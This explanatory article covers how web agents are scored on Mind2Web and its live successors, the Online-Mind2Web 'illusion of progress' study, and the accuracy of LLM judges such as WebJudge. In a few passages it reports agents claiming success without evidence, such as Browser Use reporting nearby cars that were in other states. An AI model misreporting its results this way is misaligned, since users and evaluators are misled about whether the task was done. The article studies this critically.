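# Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web: how web-agent accuracy is measured, and the "illusion of progress" critique

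## Scoring agents on recorded pages, and the first live tests

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user on websites by reading pages, clicking and typing, such as booking a hotel or finding the cheapest truck at a rental company. Most web agents combine a large language model with a scaffold, the software that shows the model each page and executes the actions it picks. Researchers compare agents by counting how many tasks they get right from a fixed set. Mind2Web is one of the most widely used sets. The first version, from 2023, tests agents on recorded copies of web pages, while later versions use live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) used one of the live versions in *An Illusion of Progress?* to argue that the field had become over-optimistic about its agents.

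Deng, Gu and colleagues at Ohio State University built the original dataset, described in *MIND2WEB* (2023), from 137 websites popular in the United States. The sites span 31 domains within travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, proposed tasks for these sites and then performed them in a browser that saved every page and action. The researchers checked each recording, removed stray actions and kept 2,350 of the 2,411 tasks. An average task takes 7.3 actions, and an average page holds 1,135 elements, such as buttons, links and text fields. The task descriptions state only a goal, so the agent has to work out the steps.

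Agents may train on 1,009 of the tasks. The other 1,341 form three test splits:

- **New tasks:** 252 tasks on websites that also occur in the training data.
- **New websites:** 177 tasks on unfamiliar sites within familiar domains.
- **New domains:** 912 tasks from information and services, two areas that Deng and colleagues kept out of training altogether.

### Scoring a single step

At each step, the agent receives the task, the recorded page and the list of actions the human worker had taken so far. It then chooses an element on the page and an operation (click, type or select), along with any text to type or option to select. The history is always correct, so an agent that chose wrongly at step two still begins step three from the page the human worker had reached.

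Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. Operation F1 compares the words of the agent's operation with the words of the recorded one. Suppose the recording has "type New York" and the agent answers "type New York City". Three of the agent's four words match, and they include every recorded word, so precision is 75%, recall is 100%, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 86%. Step success rate is stricter because it requires both the element and the operation to be right, so "New York City" fails. Deng and colleagues average these step measures within each task and then across tasks, so a two-step task counts as much as a twelve-step one. Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

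Mind2Web's own agent, MindAct, works in two stages because feeding a language model a page with a thousand elements would cost too much. A small model with 86 million parameters ranks the elements and keeps the top 50. A larger model then answers multiple-choice questions, each with five candidates and a "none" option. The elements it picks go into further rounds of questions until one is left or the model has rejected them all. On the new-task split, the shortlist contained the right element at 88.9% of steps, so the second model could not pick the right element at the other 11.1%.

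MindAct, with Google's open model Flan-T5-XL as its second stage, got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% on new domains. It completed 5.2%, 5.1% and 2.9% of tasks in full, respectively.

### From steps to tasks

MindAct's 5% task success rate is far below its 52% step success rate mostly because a task succeeds only if every step does. If each step independently had a 52% chance of success, a task of 7.3 steps would succeed with probability 0.52 to the power 7.3, or about 0.8%. That would be about two of the 252 tasks, compared with the 13 that MindAct completed.

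Variation in task length explains part of the surplus. If half the tasks in a set have 3 steps and half have 12, an agent that gets 52% of steps right completes 14% of the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, or 7% overall, even though the average task has 7.5 steps. Errors also cluster in some tasks. An agent that gets 80% of steps right on half the tasks and 24% on the other half still averages 52%, but it would complete nearly 10% of 7.3-step tasks, all of them from the easier half.

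Evenly spread errors have the opposite effect. *ScribeAgent* (Shen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) trained open models on workflows that users had recorded with a commercial documentation tool. The larger of its two agents got 51.2% of steps right on the new-task split, practically the same as MindAct, but completed no tasks. It tended to click on a text field before typing, where the recording has only the typing, so a task with a text field was likely to contain at least one failed step.

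The same multiplication makes small gains per step valuable. In the comparison that Shen and colleagues compiled, HTML-T5-XL, another 2023 model trained on Mind2Web, completed 57.8% of steps and 10.3% of tasks. That is a ninth more steps than MindAct and twice as many tasks, close to what the independence formula predicts. The formula is only approximate on a test this small. A smaller version of MindAct completed 50.3% of steps and 7.1% of tasks, five more tasks than the larger version. If steps were independent, an agent would need about 91% accuracy per step to complete half of all 7.3-step tasks, and going from 90% to 95% per step would raise its task completion from 46% to 69%.

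### Step scores from 2023 to 2026

In early 2024 another Ohio State team matched the recorded pages with screenshots and checked that the right elements were visible in them. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the resulting dataset, Multimodal-Mind2Web. Its test splits are smaller than the original's, with 177, 142 and 694 tasks. The team used it to test SeeAct, an agent built on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images.

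Researchers still report results on these recordings. Gan, Liang and colleagues (*Why Generate a Click?*, 2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on 213,000 web steps that included the Mind2Web training split. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction*, 2026) trained an older Qwen model to fill in missing parts of recorded sessions. They report one overall Mind2Web figure, without separate results for each split.

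| Agent | Year | Main model trained on Mind2Web? | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, Flan-T5-XL (Deng and colleagues) | 2023 | Yes | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| MindAct, GPT-4, on 50 tasks per split (Deng and colleagues) | 2023 | No | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| HTML-T5-XL (listed by Shen and colleagues) | 2023 | Yes | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| SeeAct, GPT-4V (Zheng and colleagues) | 2024 | No | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
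| ScribeAgent-Large with shortlist (Shen and colleagues) | 2024 | No | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (Gan and colleagues) | 2026 | Yes | 50.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, best two-model variant (Gan and colleagues) | 2026 | Yes | 51.4% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B with masked training (Zhang and colleagues) | 2026 | Apparently | 59.3% (single figure) | | |

Even the agents with "No" in the third column relied on MindAct's shortlist model, which Deng and colleagues had trained on Mind2Web.

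Over three years, step success on new tasks went from 52% to between 50% and 60%. The gain is clearer on unfamiliar websites, where ScribeAgent did as well as on familiar tasks without training on the benchmark. None of these figures comes from the large commercial models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform. Gan and colleagues note that Aguvis, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, is still ahead of all their systems on the three splits. The latest training method in the table adds only 2.2 points to its baseline of 57.1%.

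The rows are also less comparable than they look, because each paper turns the same dataset's steps into a different problem. Gan and colleagues crop each page so that the recorded element is always visible, and draw up to 64 numbered boxes, one of which always marks that element. MindAct's shortlist, by contrast, omitted the right element at one step in nine. *Bel* (2026), which presents a way of choosing among a model's candidate actions, crops pages differently and counts a step as failed when the element is out of view.

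### Correct choices that count as errors

The scoring may account for part of the plateau. Shen and colleagues reviewed ScribeAgent's failures and found many that a user would not have noticed. The agent might pick an element nested inside the recorded button, or click on a page number where the worker had clicked on "next page". It might also take a different route from the worker. On a flight-booking form, either the destination or the departure date can be entered first, but the recording contains only one order.

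They then rescored the agent under looser rules, which also accepted elements nested inside the right one and elements of the same type with the same visible text, and counted a click on a text field as typing. For the version of ScribeAgent-Large that names its element directly, without a shortlist, step success on new websites rose from 32.5% to 59.8%, and task success from zero to 11.8%. For the version with a shortlist, the looser treatment of nested elements changed step success by less than a point, because the shortlist had already mapped most of them to their parents. The large jump probably overstates the agent's accuracy a little, since a shop's results page can have twenty buttons labelled "Add to cart", and a rule that matches on text would accept the button for the wrong product. Still, the change in scoring alone raised results more than three years of new models did in the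 table above.

Deng and colleagues warned that agents could be marked as failing when they took valid alternative paths. This lowers scores, because a recording doesn't include the results of actions that nobody took while making it. The supplied history raises scores, because the agent never has to notice that it is on the wrong page and find its way back. The net effect can't be determined from the recordings alone.

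### SeeAct on live websites

Zheng and colleagues ran the same agents on the recordings and on the real sites. Their agent, SeeAct, handles each step in two stages. First, GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. The second stage, called grounding, matches that description to a specific element on the page.

They tried three ways of grounding on 30 tasks per split. Having the model choose from a text list of elements gave 39.1% step success on new tasks. Drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot gave 20.3%, because GPT-4V referred to boxes that didn't exist or gave the wrong label. Searching the page for an element that matched the model's description gave 16.1%. Step success rose to 61.9% when a human did the grounding, so the model often described the right action but failed to identify the element it applied to.

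For the live test, the researchers built a tool that passed pages from a real browser to the agent and executed its actions. A person watched every run, stopped harmful actions such as placing an order, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The 90 tasks came from all three splits and needed no login. The researchers updated expired dates and replaced tasks that the websites no longer supported.

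| Agent | Recorded pages, every step right | Recorded pages, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| MindAct, GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, human grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed 3 tasks by the offline rule and 34 on the live web. Allowing one error raises the offline count only to 11, which suggests that most of its successful live runs departed from the recorded route at two or more steps. Flan-T5-XL, which was trained on the recordings, beat SeeAct offline but finished last on live sites.

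With 90 tasks, SeeAct's 37.8% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the four-task gap between GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL could be chance. The elevenfold gap between SeeAct's offline and live scores is too large to be chance. At least for agents not trained on the recordings, the offline task score measured how closely an agent followed one worker's route much more than whether it could do the task. All four agents still succeeded less often on longer live tasks, so errors still compounded.

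### Mind2Web-Live and key nodes

Having a person watch every run does not scale. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check that software could apply on live sites without requiring a single route. It uses key nodes, which are states that every route to the goal has to pass through. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A user can arrive from the homepage or a search engine, and can filter by genre before or after sorting. But every user has to reach the page of upcoming films, apply the adventure filter and sort the list, so those are the task's three key nodes.

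The software checks each key node by the page address, the element the agent used, or what the agent entered there. Depending on the node, it requires an exact match, looks for a required string, or asks a language model whether the meaning fits. Pan and colleagues used page addresses wherever they could, because an address often stays the same when a site is redesigned. The completion rate is the share of key nodes reached, and a task succeeds when the agent has reached all of them.

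The dataset they built this way, Mind2Web-Live, began with 780 Mind2Web tasks that weren't tied to particular dates or times. About a year after Mind2Web's release, 96 of them no longer worked on the real sites. The team dropped another 142 because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were hard to pin down. That left 542 tasks with 2,439 key nodes, and 104 of the tasks form the test set. The best agent, which used GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the tasks.

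They also compared recordings with live sites on 40 tasks. Offline, MindAct got 44.3% of steps right, GPT-4 28.4% and GPT-3.5 15.5%. Live, MindAct came last, reaching 25.5% of key nodes, while GPT-4 reached 41.1% and GPT-3.5 35.4%. MindAct completed 3 whole tasks live and the other two completed 4 each, a negligible difference, so the evidence for the reversal is the key-node scores. The pages MindAct was trained on were also a year old by then, and some of its decline may be due to changes in the sites. As in SeeAct, training on the recordings raised offline scores, but the gain did not carry over to live sites.

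Live testing brought new sources of noise. The same GPT-3.5 agent, on the same operating system and browser, completed 16.5% of tasks from an American internet address and 8.65% from a British one. Websites also kept changing, so over three months the team had to delete 7 tasks and re-record 11. Xue and colleagues later built a 300-task live test partly from this material, but still judged key nodes too sensitive to website changes. They also found that 47% of 650 original Mind2Web tasks had become invalid or had outdated recordings.

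Like the recordings, key nodes can cause a correct run to be scored as a failure. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when an agent takes a valid route the annotators didn't think of. They suggested that a language model could judge the runs instead, but expected its verdicts to be only as stable as the model itself.

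## The 2025 study: most agents completed about 30% of live tasks

WebVoyager, a test from early 2024, measures how many tasks a web agent can complete on live websites. By December 2024 Browser Use, an open-source agent, had scored 89% on it, according to its developers. In January 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 87% for Operator, which controls a browser using screenshots and a virtual mouse and keyboard.

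In an April 2025 blog post, Xue, Qi and colleagues recalled that everyone at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, seemed to expect 2025 to be "the year of agents". Their group had built Mind2Web and SeeAct, and they suspected that current agents were less competent than the published numbers implied. They warned that over-optimism based on thin or biased data leads to "unrealistic expectations, and irrational decisions", and decided to test the leading agents themselves.

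WebVoyager also runs on live websites, so the drop the team reported is between two live tests with different tasks and rules. It is separate from the gap between recorded and live pages.

### What WebVoyager measured

For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) assembled 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub and Google Flights. They rewrote some Mind2Web tasks and had GPT-4 Turbo generate more from these examples. Then they checked by hand that the tasks rarely repeated each other and that the answers were on the websites. Their agent, also called WebVoyager, completed 59.1% of the tasks. On 50 Mind2Web tasks from SeeAct's live evaluation, it completed only 30%, against 26% for SeeAct. So a year before Operator appeared, the same agent scored about half as high on one set of tasks as on the other.

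Xue and colleagues thought that many WebVoyager tasks required little use of the website. To check, they wrote a simple agent that turns the task into a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer on that page, without doing anything else on the site. The agent completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks sampled across the benchmark's 15 websites. It completed 22 of 100 tasks from the team's new test, Online-Mind2Web, succeeding on nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

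One of WebVoyager's 15 sites is Google Search, so searching was the intended method for about seven of the 100 tasks. At least 44 of the successes were therefore on the other 93. WebVoyager's rules allowed this shortcut, and the agent that He and colleagues built had an action for jumping to a search engine when it got stuck. This doesn't show that Browser Use or Operator took the same shortcut.

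A later audit by the company that makes Agent-E, one of the agents in the 2025 study, found more problems. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, estimated that about 15% of the tasks require facts that a language model may have learned in training or can find with one search, such as the men's 100-metre world record. They also found that hardly any two developers had run the test the same way. For example, Skyvern, another agent developer, had changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

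Browser Use co-founder Zunic wrote in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the company removed 55 tasks as impossible and used a language model to judge the rest. Staff then reviewed the attempts that the model had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had marked as successful, so their review could raise the score but not lower it. According to its *CUA eval extra information* (2025), OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, used GPT-4o as the judge and allowed up to 200 steps per task. OpenAI warns in the same document that scores from different dates, with different tasks removed, may not be directly comparable.

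### Building the 300 tasks

Many of the old Mind2Web tasks were out of date, so Xue and colleagues couldn't reuse them all. They kept 167, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and rewrote another 24 to make them solvable or clearer. They also took 34 tasks from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for high-traffic websites. Together, the tasks cover 136 websites. Three quarters of them originated in Mind2Web, whose crowdsourced tasks they consider more realistic and varied than tasks generated by a language model.

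Some tasks are simple lookups, such as finding the baggage allowance for economy class on Qatar Airways. Others require the agent to make a meme with a frog in the background, solve a chess puzzle, or find the top-rated Manhattan hotel for four guests and then the fastest public transport from there to LaGuardia.

The difficulty levels are based on how many steps a human annotator needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium ones 6 to 10, and the 74 hard ones at least 11. Step count measures length more than difficulty, since a short task on a badly designed site can be harder than a long one on a good site. The team left out ambiguous tasks and websites with strong bot protection. Excluding those websites makes the test somewhat easier than the real web, where users want things done on protected sites too.

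On the project's code page, *Online-Mind2Web Benchmark*, Xue, Qi and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar length, on the same websites where possible. They also plan to revise the simple tasks once agents solve nearly all of them.

### Results

The team ran six agents: Operator, Browser Use, SeeAct, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and Agent-E, which has one model plan the task and another carry out each part in the browser. At least two people judged every attempt from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

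| Agent | Main model in the 2025 study | Earlier WebVoyager score | Online-Mind2Web, human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 87% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | – | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 89% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 61% | 28.0% |

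The study's blog post describes the WebVoyager scores as self-reported, but that is true only of Browser Use and Operator. The figures for Claude 3.5 and Agent-E match those in H Company's *A Research Update* (2024), where H Company's own agent came first with 67%. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) had reported a higher score for that agent, 73.2%, with human judges and GPT-4 Turbo as the model. H Company used an automatic judge and got 61%, so automatic judging doesn't always produce the higher score. The two runs also took place months apart and in different countries, which can affect results on live sites as much as the choice of judge.

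Browser Use and Operator had scored almost the same on WebVoyager, but Browser Use's score fell by 59 points and Operator's by 26. An easy test can hide a real difference between two agents because both score near the top. The one-sided review of Browser Use's failures and the tendency of WebVoyager's automatic judge to accept false claims in an agent's final answer probably also hid some of the difference.

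Akkil and colleagues later tested Operator on a revised WebVoyager that kept the same kinds of website. They named the required website in each task, replaced the easiest tasks, set dates relative to the day of the test and had two people review each attempt. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, with results ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. That is 18 points below OpenAI's figure and only 7 above Operator's score on Online-Mind2Web, so much of the drop occurred without a move to 136 unfamiliar websites. The revision changed both the tasks and the judging, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Akkil and colleagues build a competing agent, but their finding agrees with the academic team's.

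### Why Operator did better, and where it failed

Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks. Xue and colleagues attribute its lead over the older agents mainly to how it used the websites. Operator tended to set a site's filters one by one, while other agents typed most of a request into a search box. Asked to compare two Audi models, it found the comparison feature by searching the page for the word "Compare". It also checked its own work. When looking for a black blazer on Uniqlo's site, it selected blue, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

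The other agents often ignored part of the task or reported success without evidence for it. When asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed a Honda in Murrieta, California. The weaker agents also gave up early or repeated the same action when something unexpected happened, such as a pop-up window appearing.

Operator's thoroughness made it slow. On tasks it completed, it used on average 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator, and a challenging task could take up to 44 minutes. The other agents used about as many steps as a person, but the weaker ones look efficient partly because the ratio excludes failed attempts and they succeeded mostly on shorter tasks. SeeAct, for example, completed 60.2% of the easy tasks and 8.1% of the hard ones, according to the figures collected on Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* page.

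Filtering was also Operator's main weakness. Filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% of its failures, and navigation errors another 19.6%. In one task, Operator had to find used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, but it set the start year to 2001. In another, it failed to set a slider to the right flight arrival times. These attempts may look almost right to a user, who could then choose from a list that includes the wrong cars or flights.

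OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) had already reported a similar result from the company's own trials. Asked to find a London concert hall with parking, wheelchair access and a maximum price, Operator succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 10 when the prompt gave exact hours and told it to look in the filters section. At least on that website, the model could use the filters but often needed the prompt to point them out.

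Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, more than Operator, but 49.0% of the medium tasks and 32.4% of the hard ones. It completed 75 easy tasks to Operator's 69, while Operator completed 115 medium and hard tasks to Claude's 94. Operator's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the longer tasks, where the test conditions may have favoured it.

### Sampling error and unequal conditions

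With 300 tasks, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the 95% margin of error is about five points either way. The four lower agents' scores span only 2.7 points, or eight tasks, which is too small a difference to rank them. The 30-point gap between this group and Operator is far too large to be due to chance.

Operator leads Claude 3.7 by 5 points, or 15 tasks. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, and two equally good agents would differ by at least 5 points about one time in five. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, and Xue and colleagues have released the human verdicts needed to make one.

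The agents also had different step limits. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had to stop after 25 steps, a limit Xue and colleagues set to control the cost of repeated actions. Claude 3.7 had 50 steps, and the team turned off its extended reasoning, also to save money. Operator had no programming interface, so they ran it on OpenAI's website and collected the actions and screenshots there. Its attempts often produced more than 100 screenshots.

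An agent that needs 2.6 steps for each human step would take 26 steps on a ten-step task, one over the open-source agents' limit of 25. The limit probably kept Browser Use from completing some tasks, especially on travel sites. Zunic reported that in its WebVoyager run, Browser Use averaged 36.2 steps on Google Flights and 32.7 on Booking.com, but no more than 21 on any of the other 13 sites. Some of the attempts that reached the limit would have failed anyway, since agents tended to take more steps on tasks they couldn't complete. Without a rerun at a higher limit, there is no way to tell how many points Browser Use lost.

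Unlike in WebVoyager, the team also told agents not to use Google Search and started each one on the website named in the task. They wanted to measure how well agents navigate a given site, and an agent that searches elsewhere may end up on a site where the task is much easier. The rule makes sense for a comparison, but most users wouldn't mind how an agent found the right answer. It can explain only part of the drop. The simple search agent solved 22% of its Online-Mind2Web sample. Even if Browser Use had failed every task of that kind and could have solved them all by searching, its score would have risen to only about 52%, still far below 89%.

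### Newer scaffolds and newer models

The study gives good evidence that the WebVoyager scores overstated how well agents perform on a wider range of websites. It also shows that most of the agents tested had gained little over SeeAct, a simple design from early 2024. The results don't support the stronger claim that web agents had not improved at all, which the title, *An Illusion of Progress?*, could suggest.

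SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on the same version of GPT-4o, from August 2024. Using one model makes it easier to compare the scaffolds, and the near-identical scores suggest that the newer ones added little under these conditions. But SeeAct, the "early 2024" agent, was running on a model that didn't exist in early 2024. Any progress due to better models raised its score along with the others, so the comparison doesn't measure that progress. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) paired SeeAct with GPT-5, it reached 42.3%.

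The two versions of Claude allow a more direct comparison over time. The success rate almost doubled, from 29.0% for Claude 3.5 (October 2024) to 56.3% for Claude 3.7 (February 2025). The first version of the paper, in April 2025, didn't include Claude 3.7 and named Operator as the only recent agent to beat SeeAct. The May revision added Claude 3.7 and named both as exceptions. Four of the six agents still scored about 30%, so the headline finding remained correct, but the two exceptions were the newest systems in the study.

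OpenAI's announcement was more cautious than the 87% score might suggest. OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as "relatively simple" and also reported a score of 58.1% on WebArena, a test on self-hosted imitations of real websites where people score 78.2%. The WebArena score is close to Operator's 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web, but the tasks are different, so this may be a coincidence. Still, OpenAI's two scores gave readers in January 2025 reason to doubt that web agents were nearly finished.

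## How an attempt is judged a success or a failure

Scores on live websites depend on who decides whether each attempt succeeded, and how. Software can't simply compare the result with a stored answer, because some answers, such as the cheapest flight on a route, change from day to day, and many tasks, such as sorting a list of cars or making a meme, have no answer at all. Mind2Web-Live's key nodes can also stop working when a website changes.

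Xue and colleagues therefore used human verdicts as their standard. At least two people judged each attempt from its actions and screenshots, so testing six agents on 300 tasks required at least 3,600 verdicts. This is too slow for developers who want to test every new version of an agent, so the team also built WebJudge, a model that judges attempts from the same kinds of evidence.

### WebJudge on one task

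Operator's failed search for used Mercedes cars on KBB, a car-pricing site, shows how WebJudge works. The task required model years 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price, but Operator's filter started at 2001.

WebJudge first prompts a language model to list the task's key points from the task description alone. In this example, they would be used cars, Mercedes-Benz, model years 2004 to 2012, and highest price first. The model must not add requirements that the task doesn't state, and it must treat words such as "highest", "cheapest" and "latest" as requiring the use of the site's sorting function.

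Next, the model describes each screenshot separately and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it helps show whether the agent completed the task. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more. KBB's homepage would probably score low, and a page with the year filter open would score high. This selection keeps a long attempt from overloading the model with images.

The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with its notes on them, and the full list of actions, and then gives a verdict. It should reject this attempt because the year range is too broad.

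The instructions for the verdict include this case, listing a 2001–2012 filter on a task that requires 2004–2012 as an example of failure. Another example, a 2000–2014 filter for cars made before 2015, fits a task in the test about used Audis. Xue and colleagues seem to have written the instructions partly in response to attempts like those they then used to measure the judge. The agreement rates may therefore be slightly higher than they would be on new tasks.

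### Why WebJudge ignores the agent's answer

Many agents end with a message to the user, which WebJudge does not receive. A judge that relies on these messages will accept some failed attempts, because the messages can be wrong. In the Michigan car search on CarMax, Browser Use reported "some Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood", although the first two cars on its list were in Wisconsin and California. In another attempt, it presented a job as the most recent without sorting the listings by date.

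WebVoyager's judge reads the final answer and all the screenshots, but not the list of actions. Using GPT-4o, it agreed with the human annotators on only 73.9% of attempts. Xue and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to false claims in the answers. The judge also did worse on long attempts, where it had to process every screenshot at once. An older judge used only the last screenshot, so on long attempts it could miss a filter that the agent had set earlier.

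The evaluation leaves out the agent's answer, so it can miss errors on tasks that ask a question. An agent can open the right page on baggage allowances, tell the user the wrong weight, and still pass. The human annotators also judged from actions and screenshots, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule out this error.

In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents reach the right page but fail to extract the right information. On 100 information-extraction tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page in 43%, but reached it and extracted the right information in only 21%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 34% and 16%. The team designed these tasks to be hard, with answers in places such as financial footnotes and charts, so the gap between the two rates is probably smaller on Online-Mind2Web.

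### Filters and keyword searches

WebJudge's instructions are strict about how an agent meets the conditions in a task. If the task calls for filters, the agent must apply them and the page must show the effect. Typing all the requirements into a search box counts as a failure "since it cannot guarantee that all results meet the requirements". Ranges must match exactly. If the task is to find products under $50, a filter for products under $25 fails, even though every result costs less than $50. A filter for "2+ beds" fails when the task requires exactly two.

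The agent doesn't need to use a filter if the page already shows every available item. It still succeeds if it does everything correctly but the website finds no match.

A task such as finding the lowest-priced 27- to 32-inch Samsung or LG monitor with a 4K IPS display shows most clearly why this rule is needed. Three agents each typed one loose query into the shop's search box. The results of such a search can include other sizes and brands and may not be sorted by price, so a judge can't tell from a screenshot of them whether the agent found the cheapest suitable monitor.

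But a user who gets the right monitor has no reason to care how the agent found it. An agent could search by keyword, check every product, choose the right one and still fail. Under this rule, the score partly measures how an agent uses a website, which favors agents that set filters one by one, as Operator does.

### What the agreement rate hides

Averaged over the six agents in the 2025 study, WebJudge matched the human verdicts on 83.6% of attempts when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A third version, WebJudge-7B, reached 87.0%. It uses a small open model, which the team trained to select screenshots, and o4-mini for the other two steps. It therefore calls the large model only twice per attempt, while the other versions need an extra call for every screenshot. On the three agents whose attempts were excluded from the training data, WebJudge-7B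 matched the human verdicts 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the plain o4-mini version.

People don't always agree with each other either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of 84 web-agent attempts from other benchmarks. But high agreement is easy to reach when most attempts fail. A judge that rejected everything would agree with the annotators on 70% of Browser Use's attempts, while WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o, agreed on 71.3%.

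The agreement rate also combines two opposite errors, accepting a failed attempt and rejecting a successful one, but the published figures are enough to separate them. Every disagreement is one of these errors, so their shares add up to 100% minus the agreement rate. False acceptances raise the judge's score and false rejections lower it, so the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections equals the judge's score minus the human score.

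For Operator, the GPT-4o judge agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of attempts. It gave a score of 71.8%, while the annotators gave 61.3%. The two errors therefore add up to 18.2 points and differ by 10.5, which means that the judge wrongly accepted about 14% of all attempts and wrongly rejected about 4%. The same calculation works for the other versions:

| WebJudge version, judging Operator | Agreement | Judge's score | Wrongly accepted, of all attempts | Wrongly rejected, of all attempts | Effect on score |
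|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 71.8% | 14.4% | 3.9% | +10.5 points |
| o4-mini | 83.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 9.7% | −3.0 points |
| WebJudge-7B | 86.3% | 59.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% | −2.3 points |

As judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini differ by two points in agreement with human verdicts, but GPT-4o raises Operator's score by 10.5 points while o4-mini lowers it by 3. About one in six of o4-mini's verdicts is wrong, but its score is close to the human one because most of the errors cancel out. That may be good enough for estimating a success rate. It is less useful for picking out successful attempts as training data, since about 11% of the attempts that o4-mini accepted had failed. For GPT-4o, the figure was 20%.

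The GPT-4o judge's inflation of scores is mostly a consistent bias. When Xue and colleagues ran it three times, the standard deviation of an agent's score averaged only 1.1 points. The o4-mini judge is consistently strict. On attempts from five other benchmarks, 82% of its success verdicts were right, but it identified only 48% of the attempts experts had marked as successful.

### Different errors for different agents

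In the 2025 results, the judge's errors differed between agents, so a developer can't measure them once and apply the same correction to every agent. The o4-mini version of WebJudge scored SeeAct 0.7 points below the human annotators, but it scored Claude 3.7 lower by 9 points. Operator led Claude 3.7 by 5 points in the human verdicts and by 11 in o4-mini's. The other two versions of WebJudge also at least doubled the lead.

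Stronger agents' failures seem harder to spot. By the same arithmetic, the GPT-4o judge accepted 37% of Operator's failed attempts and 28% of Claude 3.7's, but only 14% to 21% of the four weaker agents' failures. A likely reason is that a strong agent often gets everything right except one filter, while a weak agent may stop halfway.

A more rigorous study by Li found the same pattern, mostly outside web browsing. It mainly examined 35 coding agents' attempts to fix 250 software problems, using automatic tests to check which fixes worked. Three model judges accepted many of the failed fixes, and did so more often when the agent was stronger. On the same problems, the judges accepted failures from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half. Li also analysed 1,106 web-agent attempts from other benchmarks, where all 15 automatic evaluators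 were more likely to accept the strongest agent's failures than other agents' failures on the same tasks. But there were only four web agents, so the overall link between their strength and false acceptance could be due to chance.

Yutori, which develops web agents, published more recent figures for Online-Mind2Web itself in *Introducing Navigator* (2025). It listed human and WebJudge scores for its own agent, Navigator, and four others.

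| Agent | Human verdicts | WebJudge | Difference | Both scores from the same attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | −14.0 | Apparently |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | −11.7 | Apparently |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | −3.0 | Yes |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | −13.3 | No |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | +4.3 | No |

Claude 4.5 ranks last by human verdicts and second by WebJudge, but the two scores come from different runs. Yutori took the two Claude models' human scores from Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* and calculated their WebJudge scores from its own runs. The gap therefore mixes the judge's errors with differences between the runs, such as the scaffold and the state of the websites. Yutori suspected that earlier evaluations had underrated Claude 4.5, because it was the closest rival to Navigator in Yutori's own product.

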